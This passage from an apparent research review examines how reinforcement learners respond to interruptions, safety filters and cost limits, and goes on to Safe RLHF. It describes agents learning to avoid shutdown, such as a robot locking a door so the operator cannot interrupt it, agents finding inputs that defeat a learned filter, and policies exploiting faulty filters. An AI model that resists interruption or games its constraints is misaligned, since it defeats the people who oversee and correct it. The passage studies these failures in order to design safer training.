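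It is less clear how *policy-gradient* methods, including the language-model algorithms PPO and GRPO, respond to enforcement. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest of them, REINFORCE, on a choice between arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, under an enforcement rule that favours whichever arms the policy makes unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to put most of their probability on the worst arm and averaged a reward of 0.55, while Q-learning kept choosing the best arm and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the best two arms and averaged −0.54, and they leave its general behaviour to later work. Part of the explanation is that policy-gradient methods rely on an identity that recovers a slope from scores alone, and this identity requires the recorded action to come from the policy's own probabilities. An override breaks that condition if the developers record the executed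 action. The condition holds, and the optimizer responds to the enforcement, if they instead record the action the policy chose and the override depends only on that action and the state.

### Learning as if no one will interrupt

The idea that some algorithms ignore interruptions is older. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work therefore falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from working outdoors. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data would probably introduce another bias.

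Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, after any number of interruptions, it comes to act as if no one will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that standard Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains the property if its update uses an action drawn from the policy instead of the one the interruption imposed, a change that Langlois and Everitt later call virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealized agent that no computer could run but that can learn every deterministic computable environment, so great learning ability does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

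The guarantee requires the learner to keep trying every action, so interruptions cannot always succeed during training. One schedule in the proof lets them take effect with probability 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c equal to 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice, though even a small failure rate is too high for a hazard that must never occur.

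Hiding the off switch from an agent's sensors does not prevent the agent from learning to avoid being switched off, as Riedl and Harrison (2017) explain in *Enter the Matrix*. An agent that explores may happen to lock a door, which keeps the operator out and earns more reward because the episode runs longer. The optimizer will then reinforce locking the door, even though the policy has never observed a switch. A constraint left out of the policy's inputs still affects training as long as it changes the reward.

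Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the effect of the interruption instead. When an operator takes over, software redirects the agent's sensors and commands to a simulation of the same task, where it continues to earn reward, so the optimizer has no lost reward to learn from. The approach worked in simple gridworlds, but they offer no proof that it always will. The simulation must be exactly as hard as the real task, since any difference would again give the agent a reason to seek or avoid interruption. The agent must also be unable to inspect or change the rerouting software.

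### A filter that belongs to the environment

Oh and colleagues make what looks like the opposite recommendation, that the learner should adapt fully to enforcement, with no safety term in its reward.

The theorem relies on a precise idea of which situations are safe. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If it is 0.4 metres from a wall, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. The *maximal safe set* contains every state from which some way of acting avoids failure for ever, and a safe action is one that is certain to keep the robot inside that set. A *perfect filter* meets two conditions:

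1. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter's output is a safe action.
2. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The second condition makes the filter *least restrictive*. It lets the robot approach the wall at full speed until the last moment when braking still works.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the optimizer records the proposal with the reward and next state that followed. The filter outputs only safe actions, and it outputs every safe action for some proposal. The best result from choosing among all proposals therefore equals the best result from choosing among safe actions. This holds in every state, so the long-run values are also equal. A policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment therefore also comes within ε of the best return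 of any safe policy, provided it runs through the same filter.

The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. Its convergence guarantees cover only algorithms already guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments, and only if their conditions on exploration still hold with the filter in place. A large network that fails to reach the optimum without a filter may also fail to reach it with one.

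Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds. The car drives to a goal among pillars and walls in the first task, and follows a circle as fast as it can inside a walled square in the second. One version of the filter simulates up to 100 steps ahead, applying the proposed action and then a learned fallback policy, and permits the action only if the car can come almost to a stop. This version had no violations in 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. A less computationally demanding version uses a learned estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. Returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, and on the circle task the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher final return.

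These results support the theorem, but the constraint was still part of learning. The developers first trained the fallback policy for two million steps on a numerical measure of distance to failure, and the violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. The task policy also had range readings for the walls and pillars. It received no penalty for being overridden and no input about the filter's decisions.

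Whether a learner should ignore enforcement or adapt to it depends on the kind of enforcement. Adapting is safe when the filter is correct, fixed, out of the agent's reach and still present after training, because the agent can then earn more reward only by finding a better safe policy. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that adapts may learn to exploit the failure.

### Errors, changes and influence

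If the filter wrongly permits an unsafe action that earns high reward, the best policy in the filtered environment takes that action. The reasoning of the theorem still applies, with "safe" replaced by "permitted". A robot whose governor fails against low sun can learn from ordinary rewards alone to speed on the sunlit side of the street. The low violation counts of Oh and colleagues' imperfect filter do not rule this out, because a violation ended the episode and forfeited all later reward, which discouraged the policy from using the filter's errors. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but without any guarantees. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a widely used way of certifying such filters also violates the conditions under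 which developers could swap in a new policy without repeating the safety argument.

Changing a correct filter after training causes a milder problem. Suppose the developers raise the speed cap from 1 to 1.5. A robot that learned to command a speed of 2 now drives at 1.5 and earns the new best reward, 3.75. One that learned to command 1 still drives at 1 and earns 3. Both policies were optimal under the old cap, so training under that cap does not determine how well a policy will do under the new one.

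The theorem also treats the filter as a fixed function of the state and the proposed action, which rules out tampering by definition. In a real machine, a policy may be able to cover a camera, and the filter would then have to treat that as unsafe and block it in advance. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent found inputs that defeated a learned filter.

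Influence can also pass through people. In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, two self-driving cars travel in single file, and the passenger in front, Adam, often takes over to brake. Braking slows both cars and reduces their reward, but Adam does not brake when the second car is very close because he fears a collision. The second car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his controls still work. Making each car's algorithm safely interruptible on its own does not solve this, because each car also learns from the other's behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the cars can avoid this bias if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their learning.

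### Taking the filter away

If the developers remove the governor, neither kind of learner is safe by default. In the one-decision problem, a learner that ignored the governor maximizes the reward it would get without one, so it drives at 2, twice the limit. A learner that adapted to the governor may command any speed from 1 upward, since all of them earned the same reward under the governor. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function, and safe interruptibility preserves only the behaviour that function favours, so it preserves the speed limit only if keeping to the limit already earns the most reward.

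*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the effect in a two-player version of Snake, with a filter that blocked moves likely to end in a collision. Each trained agent played 1,000 games with the filter and 1,000 without it. The agent trained without the filter won 913 games with it and 870 without it, while the agent trained with the filter won 906 and 698. The first agent had collided during training, lost reward and learned to keep clear, but the filter had prevented those losses for the second. A penalty for blocked moves recovered only part of the difference. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, tested them with and without filters, and concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding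 under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the filter with a probability that falls during training, so that the agent gradually encounters the consequences of its own unsafe choices.

Adding a filter only after training creates a different problem. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends Oh and colleagues' theorem to competitive games and tests it on simulated four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a field. Policies trained and run with the same filter won 76.5% of games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding that filter to policies trained with a Lagrangian penalty raised the share of games without violations from 69.1% to 91.5%, but raised the win rate only from 37.2% to 44.6%. These policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and the corrections spoiled their play. In a second game with separate attackers and defenders, adding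 the filter to policies trained by ending episodes at a violation cut their win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and did not make them safer.

Many real overrides are temporary, and a policy with memory can perform worse after they end. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose networks carry information from one moment to the next. During an override, the network keeps updating its memory from manoeuvres it did not choose, and the risk of collision rises once it regains control. They then gave the network information about the interruption as an input, and their best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% without worsening performance on uninterrupted flights.

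## Simulated control experiments with safety filters

Whether training with a safety filter helps depends on how the filter corrects an unsafe action and what information the optimizer receives about the correction. Simulated experiments that vary these factors separately are the closest available to a controlled comparison of derivative, score and event exposure.

### Masking, replacement and projection

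*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides filters into three types. Suppose the delivery robot can command any speed from −2 (reverse) to 2 metres per second (forward), and only speeds between −1 and 1 are safe near people.

*Masking* prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action. When the actions are separate options, such as "fast" and "slow", it removes the unsafe ones. When they form a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues compress all commands into the safe range, so 1.6 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.3.

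*Replacement* leaves safe commands unchanged and substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute doesn't have to resemble the original. For a command of 1.6, the substitute could be a random speed between −1 and 1 or a fixed failsafe action such as stopping.

*Projection* substitutes the nearest safe action. A command of 1.6 becomes 1, and a command of 0.6 stays as it is.

The three types lead the robot to try different speeds. Early in training, a policy might spread its commands evenly between −2 and 2, so that half of them are unsafe. Projection then makes the robot drive at exactly −1 or 1 half the time, while masking and random replacement keep the executed speeds evenly spread over the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the definitions that projection explores the boundary of the safe set far more than its interior. This conclusion concerns the actions a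 learner tries, not the ones it finally prefers. In their experiments, they also noticed two side effects of projection. An action at the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost no safe actions to choose from. Small numerical errors could also push a projected action over the limit. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe set instead.

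### The same projection in two places

Markgraf and colleagues used projection to compare event exposure with derivative exposure. Their algorithms train two networks, a policy and a *critic*, which estimates the long-run reward. In the simplest case, the policy shifts its action in whichever direction raises that estimate.

In the first arrangement, the filter is part of the environment, so the critic receives the proposed action and must learn the filter's effect from the rewards. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the critic receives only safe actions, and the optimizer uses the chain rule to calculate how changing the proposal would affect the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements, so any difference in results must come from the learning process.

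Suppose wet pavement makes 0.7 the robot's best speed and the reward is −(x − 0.7)², where x is the speed after filtering. The policy commands 1.6, and the filter reduces this to 1. The filter would also reduce commands of 1.2 and 2 to 1, so all three earn −0.09. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

Aliasing affects both arrangements. When the filter is in the environment, an accurate critic is flat for commands above 1, so its gradient doesn't push the command down. When the filter is in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed speed of 1 is −0.6, which favours slowing down. But the chain rule multiplies that slope by the rate at which the executed speed changes with the command, which is zero for commands above 1. If an action has several components, the gradient keeps the directions along the edge of the safe set but loses the direction back inside.

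Gradients that pass through a projection therefore do not show how to make an unsafe proposal less unsafe, although a developer might expect exposing the derivatives to provide this information. They describe how the executed action would change, and that action is safe whatever the policy proposes.

The loss of gradient is worse when the filter is part of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic is flat above the limit only if it is perfect. A real critic is a smooth approximation and may keep a slight slope just above the limit. In the policy version, the zero gradient comes from an exact calculation, so errors in the critic cannot remove it.

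### Penalties that restore the lost direction

In the environment version, the usual remedy is score exposure, in which developers subtract a penalty from the reward equal to w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. This does not work in the policy version, because the slope of any reward must still pass through the filter. Earlier researchers instead added this penalty to the policy's loss, where the optimizer can differentiate it directly. At a command of 1.6, the penalty has a slope of 1.2w, which lowers the command. The slope shrinks as the command approaches 1, so the penalty brings the policy to the edge of the safe set but not inside.

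Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the sum of future penalties for a proposed action. A command at the limit may need no correction now but lead to one a moment later, so the slope of this critic can move the policy past that limit and into the safe set.

They tested all five versions with TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each situation. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a simulated quadrotor, steering a point around three obstacles to a goal, and running the battery and heat pump of a building. Each entry in the table is the average return over seven training runs. Returns are negative, so values nearer zero are better. For the three versions with a penalty, the table gives the best result among four values of w.

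| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with distance loss | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, the filter in the policy did slightly better on the pendulum and much worse on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge. With one of the two remedies, it matched or beat the penalized environment version on every task, according to Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, but it needed roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Choosing the best w after testing inflates the results of all the versions with penalties.

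The distance loss worked best on the obstacle task, where an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal and the best safe path runs close to it. Bringing the policy to the edge of the safe set was enough there. On the other tasks, the best action was often well inside the safe set, and the penalty critic did better.

The location of the filter made no difference for A2C, which samples actions from the policy's probabilities. Its critic estimates the value of a situation, not of an action, and its optimizer uses the slope of the log probability of the proposed action, so it never differentiates the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements then produce identical updates at every step. A penalty still made a large difference. On the pendulum, the best reward penalty raised A2C's average from −177 to −25 and cut corrections from 170 per episode to fewer than one.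 The proof does not cover PPO, the algorithm used in much of the later robot work.

### Four ways to record a correction

Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of entering a corrected action in the training data. Suppose again that the robot proposes 1.6 and the filter makes it drive at 1. The developers can record:

1. the proposal, 1.6, with the reward that driving at 1 earned;
2. the proposal with that reward minus a penalty for the correction;
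3. the executed action, 1, with the reward it earned;
4. both the second and the third.

The experiments tested these records on a pendulum and a quadrotor, with five algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Every filtered method avoided violations throughout training, whereas the unfiltered ones still had some after converging. On the quadrotor, replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection and needed fewer corrections. The second record, with a penalty, gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection, and its average reward exceeded that of the unfiltered algorithms.

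Action aliasing may explain part of this pattern. The first record did much worse with projection than with replacement, and a penalty distinguishes proposals that would otherwise look identical. Recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the policy would rarely have chosen the recorded action, which is a particular problem for PPO.

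The advantage of a penalty may depend on the task. On balancing tasks, the position that earns the most reward is also a safe one, so a penalty for corrections and the task reward favor similar behavior. On Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task, the penalty and the reward conflict. With A2C, a penalty weight of 1 lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per episode. On the building task with TD3, the same weight in the environment version eliminated corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy has learned the task.

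### A drone that trains with its filter on

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied how the filter affects the speed of learning. Their filter simulates the next 20 steps of flight and makes the smallest change that keeps a safe path available. They combined filtering actions during training, subtracting α times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and starting every episode from a state the filter could certify as safe.

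The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, around a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would violate them. With α = 1, the policy violated a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for ordinary PPO and 67.0% for the best version with a plain penalty for violations. The 0.22% occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter's calculation would always have a solution.

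Drones trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed. They passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 40% as many steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching 200 took roughly twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps is more valuable on a physical drone, where every step uses flight time and violations can break the machine.

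Training with the filter also reduced *chattering*, the oscillation that repeated overrides cause. With the filter on during testing, the rate of change in motor commands, used to measure chattering, averaged 16.4 for ordinary PPO, 7.5 for the combined method with α = 1 and 3.0 with α = 100. But training with a plain violation penalty and no filter lowered it to 3.2, so much of the reduction does not require training with a filter.

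The researchers then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The average return was 316 for the combined method with α = 1, 312 for a policy trained with only a violation penalty, and 264 for ordinary PPO. On hardware, training with the filter clearly beat ignoring the limit, but it was only slightly better than using the penalty alone. Its larger advantage over the penalty was fewer violations during training, 6.3% against 14.3%.

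### Robots that learn through a filter without a safety reward

Wu and colleagues' (2026) system for four-legged robots and the system in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) omit the correction penalty and train the task policy on the task reward alone. Both learn their filters from simulated experience, so the guarantee that Oh and colleagues proved for perfect filters does not apply to either.

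In FAITH, a safety critic estimates the worst future harm that an action could lead to. A second network learns to change proposed actions slightly so that this estimate falls below zero. Its loss is the size of the change plus a weight λ times any remaining predicted harm. The safety networks therefore receive score and derivative information about the constraint, while the optimizer for the task policy receives only the task reward earned with the filter in place.

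Zhang and colleagues first tested the system on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration. Positions between −1 and 1 are safe, but the reward draws the point towards −2 or 2. The trained system stayed safe whenever the starting state made that possible. Its return was −220.6, against −219.4 for a mathematically optimal safe controller. It achieved this by braking close to the last moment at which braking still worked, a behaviour called boundary hugging, which is the correct solution for this reward.

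Training through the filter was necessary for that performance. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return fell to −230.5 and 97.5% of episodes were safe. On a simulated car that earns reward for circling, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Among Wu and colleagues' racing robots, the best policy that received the filter only after training won 53.5% of games, far fewer than the policies trained through it. The tournament's strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the filter-trained robot, compared with 54 to 75 points against the alternatives.

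FAITH also controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that walked near areas reserved for people. The robot stayed out of those areas in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in only 80.4%. A simpler filter, which modeled the robot as a moving point, achieved the same safety with returns 8% to 11% lower than FAITH's. That comparison changes both the filter and the training, because the walking policy used with the simpler filter had not trained with it.

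Wu and colleagues' racing robots had a safety rate of 90.0%, lower than the humanoid's, but their opponents moved and tried to win, and some had no filter of their own. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the humanoid at the start of each episode, its safety rate dropped to 85.5%. It often fell away from the reserved area instead of keeping its balance, because its filter prioritized the area's safety over the task reward.

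Both groups ran their policies on hardware. Against a human opponent, Wu and colleagues' robot succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, attacker and defender. The best alternative, trained by ending an episode whenever a constraint was violated, succeeded in five of ten as attacker and six of ten as defender. Ten trials per role are too few to tell whether the difference is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their humanoid without measuring its safety rate.

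### When developers remove the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their simulated drones without the filter. The table compares average returns for the same trained policies.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

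The setting that worked best with the filter produced a drone policy that could barely fly the course without it. Under a weak penalty, the policy lost little reward for proposing extreme actions as long as the filter corrected them. With a penalty ten times stronger, the policy proposed nearly the same actions that were executed, and it kept its average return when the filter was removed, although results varied much more between runs and starting points. Every policy violated the safety limits without the filter, but larger penalties made violations less frequent.

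*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports an even larger failure for three simulated robots among four obstacles. Without the filter, policies from a standard algorithm, SAC, collided in 98.3% of episodes, which the paper attributes to action aliasing. Policies from IQL, which stays closer to the actions in its training data, collided in 8.0%. Training the policy to imitate the filter's corrected actions as well as to earn reward eliminated collisions in the original setting for every version tested. With 16 robots, a number not used in training, these versions had collision rates between 2% and 13%. Giving reward more weight relative to imitation helped more robots reach their goals but increased collisions in the crowded setting.

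Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, designed their training so that they could remove the filter afterwards. They used a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive in safe states, such as the distance to an obstacle. Their filter lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to h. If the constant is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach at 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre it must slow to 0.5 metres per second. They also added a reward term that favours proposals that meet this condition without correction. The resulting policy controlled a physical humanoid that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with a filter alone may never internalize the constraint, and the drone results with small α support this claim. However, their demonstration does not provide the safety guarantee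 that a runtime filter can offer.

### When the filter is wrong

Most of these experiments cannot test constraint gaming, because the simulator measures the limit exactly. Two of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons come closer to testing it, because the filter was faulty. In one, they trained PPO through a barrier filter that assumed the moving point could change speed instantly, although it needed time to brake. With a cautious setting, 99.95% of episodes were safe and the return was −241.4. With a looser setting, no episode was safe and the return rose to −187.5, far above what the optimal safe controller earned. In the other, they cut the maximum λ in FAITH to a quarter of its usual value. Only 0.01% of episodes were then safe, and the return was −208.2.

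The task policies received no gradient from these filters, no penalty and no description of the constraint. They still learned, from ordinary reward alone, behaviour that the filters failed to stop. However, the reward drew them directly towards the limit, so they did not need to search for an obscure flaw. They also had no input that distinguished an inspection from normal operation, so they could not have learned to behave safely only during inspections.

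## Cost limits in the training objective, from simulated robots to RLHF

Unlike a safety filter, which corrects single actions, a cost limit in the training objective caps the total unsafe behaviour an episode may contain on average. Developers set the limit, and the optimizer trades unsafe behaviour against reward. In theory the best policy lies exactly at the limit whenever the limit binds, but trained networks seldom reach the exact optimum, so researchers have to find out by experiment where they settle.

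### Final costs on eight simulated tasks

Spoor and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In four of them, a small robot on a plane moves in a circle, reaches a goal, presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding forbidden areas or objects. In the other four, walking robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit. Each task had a tighter and a looser limit on average cost, which were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. The optimizer received the cost as a score, through a Lagrangian penalty added to PPO. The policy received sensor readings but not the limit.

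The experiment compared three ways to set the penalty weight. The first fixed it at a value chosen from a sweep of 25 weights on each task. The second adjusted it according to the running total of past violations. The third used a PI controller, which also responds to the current violation. The table gives the cost at the end of training, averaged over ten runs, as a percentage of the limit.

| Task | Tighter limit: fixed weight | Tighter: running total | Tighter: PI controller | Looser limit: fixed weight | Looser: running total | Looser: PI controller |
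|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 39 | 96 | 41 | 19 | 80 | 93 |
| Goal | 85 | 91 | 275 | 102 | 102 | 123 |
| Button | 114 | 78 | 156 | 56 | 107 | 99 |
| Push | 119 | 89 | 107 | 112 | 101 | 81 |
| Hopper | 25 | 98 | 106 | 107 | 89 | 87 |
| Walker | 12 | 91 | 119 | 103 | 95 | 104 |
| Half-cheetah | 19 | 89 | 67 | 71 | 79 | 97 |
| Ant | 2 | 111 | 74 | 127 | 81 | 94 |

Policies ended at 78% to 111% of the limit with the running total, averaging 92%, and at 2% to 127% with fixed weights. Both methods gave the optimizer a cost score, but only the running total used the limit during training, because a fixed weight stays the same whether the policy is under the limit or over it. A visible limit therefore draws policies towards it from both sides. While the cost is below the limit, the running total lowers the weight, which weakens the pressure to keep the cost down.

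The cost can rise in this way even when the return barely improves. On the circle task with the looser limit, the fixed weight produced a cost of 4.8 and a return of 45.2, while the PI controller produced a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1, about five times the cost with only 2% more return. On the goal task, the higher cost came with a much higher return. Under the tighter limit, the running total produced a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6, while the PI controller overshot to a cost of 27.5 and produced a return of 22.3.

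Spoor and colleagues trace these differences to the return–cost frontier, the curve of the best return available at each level of cost. On the circle task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On the button task, it is roughly straight. For the hopper, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The right fixed weight varies with the frontier's shape. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the weight from 4.33 to 7.95 on the button task, but only from 0.80 to 1.07 on the circle task. No method of setting the weight was best on every task, and the best method could differ between the two limits on the same task.

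Results also varied between runs. For the half-cheetah under the looser limit of 400, the running total gave an average cost of 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so some of the ten policies probably exceeded the limit even though the average was below it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they want. They plot the oscillations that a running total can cause but do not measure their size. They tested the PI controller with only one setting, so its overshoots in seven of the sixteen cases are weak evidence against PI controllers in general.

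### A limit on the average is a budget

A robot that averages a cost of 24 under a limit of 25 complies as fully as one that averages 2, and it may have used the difference to finish its task sooner. Developers who set a limit allow any average cost up to it, so a figure of 98% in the table does not indicate unsafe learning.

However, the cost of a single episode can be far from the average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Sauté RL* with a simulated double pendulum, a pole with two joints that the policy must keep balanced. They designed the task so that reward and safety cost rise together. Two standard constrained methods, one of them Lagrangian, met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. In a few episodes, the policies behaved much as if they had no constraint. The simulation was deterministic, so the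 spread came from what the policies had learned, not from chance.

### A barrier near the limit

To keep policies off the limit, Yang and colleagues' *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO) penalizes them before they reach it, using the barrier with a straight last stretch described earlier. PCPO also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit. The bonus grows with an action's expected effect on cost divided by the room that remains, and it applies only when the policy is close to the limit. The formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount, and only the barrier distinguishes between them.

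Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the four running robots and set each limit at half the cost that an unconstrained policy incurs. The table compares PCPO with two Lagrangian baselines: TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to PPO's predecessor TRPO, and APPO, which was designed to reduce oscillation. Each entry averages six runs.

| Robot (cost limit) | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, cost | APPO: return, cost | PCPO: return, cost |
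|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1307, 259 | 1150, 249 | 1342, 239 |
| Walker (333) | 2785, 295 | 2798, 336 | 3572, 313 |
| Ant (465) | 3444, 467 | 3469, 460 | 3752, 449 |
| Half-cheetah (450) | 3303, 515 | 3373, 449 | 3747, 432 |

APPO finished within about 1% of every limit, closer than any other method in either study. PCPO finished at between 94% and 97% of the limit, so its early penalty left a margin of only a few per cent. Increasing its barrier parameter raised both return and cost, as theory predicts, because a larger value narrows the margin.

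PCPO had the highest average return of the three methods on all four robots, but its confidence intervals overlap with those of TRPO-Lagrangian on each one. The two methods differ much more clearly in consistency. On the half-cheetah, the 95% interval for cost was ±16 with PCPO and ±294 with TRPO-Lagrangian. A barrier alone was not enough to keep the cost within the limit. IPO, an earlier method with an ordinary log barrier, finished 3% to 9% over the limit on three of the four robots. A barrier keeps the solution inside the limit only if the optimizer has the true current cost, and these methods estimate it from samples. Comparing PCPO with the Lagrangian baselines cannot separate the effect of its barrier from that of its bonus.

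### A policy that observes its remaining budget

In all these experiments the optimizer used the limit, but the policy did not observe it. Sootla and colleagues gave it to the policy as well. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the fraction of the budget remaining to the policy's input. With a budget of 40, this fraction starts at 1, and a cost of 10 lowers it to 0.75. If it drops below zero, the environment replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose total cost is finite respects the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty is finite, so the guarantee is approximate.

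The method combines observation exposure with a consequence in the reward, and Sootla and colleagues removed each in turn on the double pendulum:

- Policies that observed the budget but received no penalty behaved like unconstrained ones. The input alone did not change what training rewarded.
- Policies that received the penalty but did not observe the budget incurred far less cost than they were allowed, and they performed the task much worse. They could not tell a careful episode from one that had nearly exhausted the budget, so they had to be cautious in both.

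The full method used almost the entire budget. Across six penalty sizes, the average cost was between 37.6 and 38.4 out of 40, and the 95th percentile was between 39.4 and 39.7. Even a penalty of zero, which only stops the reward once the budget has run out, gave an average of 37.6, though with more outlying episodes. Policies trained this way stay close to the limit in nearly every episode, whereas a Lagrangian policy may do so only on average. Observing the budget therefore led policies to use more of it and keep to it more reliably.

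The benefit depends on the task. On a simpler pendulum task that always started near the same position, removing the budget input did little harm because the remaining budget at each point was similar in every episode. On a navigation task, the full method still broke the limit in a few episodes and had a lower average return than the Lagrangian baseline, which broke the limit regularly. Sootla and colleagues tested most policies on 100 episodes each, and seeing no violations in 100 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

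Because the budget is an input, developers can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outlying episodes. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 made the policies safer at both 40 and 80. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also extends the policy's input, but for tasks that have no final step.

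### Safe RLHF

A simulator calculates cost exactly, but nobody can write an exact formula for how harmful a chatbot's answer is. Developers who want to limit that harm must first train a model to estimate it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF in this way.

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two answers is better overall. Dai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers judge separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and safe ones below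 zero, so zero is the estimated boundary between them.

Dai and colleagues first state a strict constraint, that no answer may have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this for every possible answer, so they limit the average cost instead.

They applied the method in three rounds, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. In each round, PPO adjusted the language model to raise its reward minus λ times its cost. The cost model's output entered as a number at the end of each answer, which is score exposure. The language model received the user's prompt but neither the cost nor the limit. Between updates of the language model, the multiplier changed as follows:

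log λ ← log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, an average cost 2 above or below the limit raises or lowers λ by about 8%. The percentage change is smaller when λ is smaller. When λ has fallen to 0.1, the same violation raises it by less than 1%, so the penalty recovers slowly after a long period of compliance.

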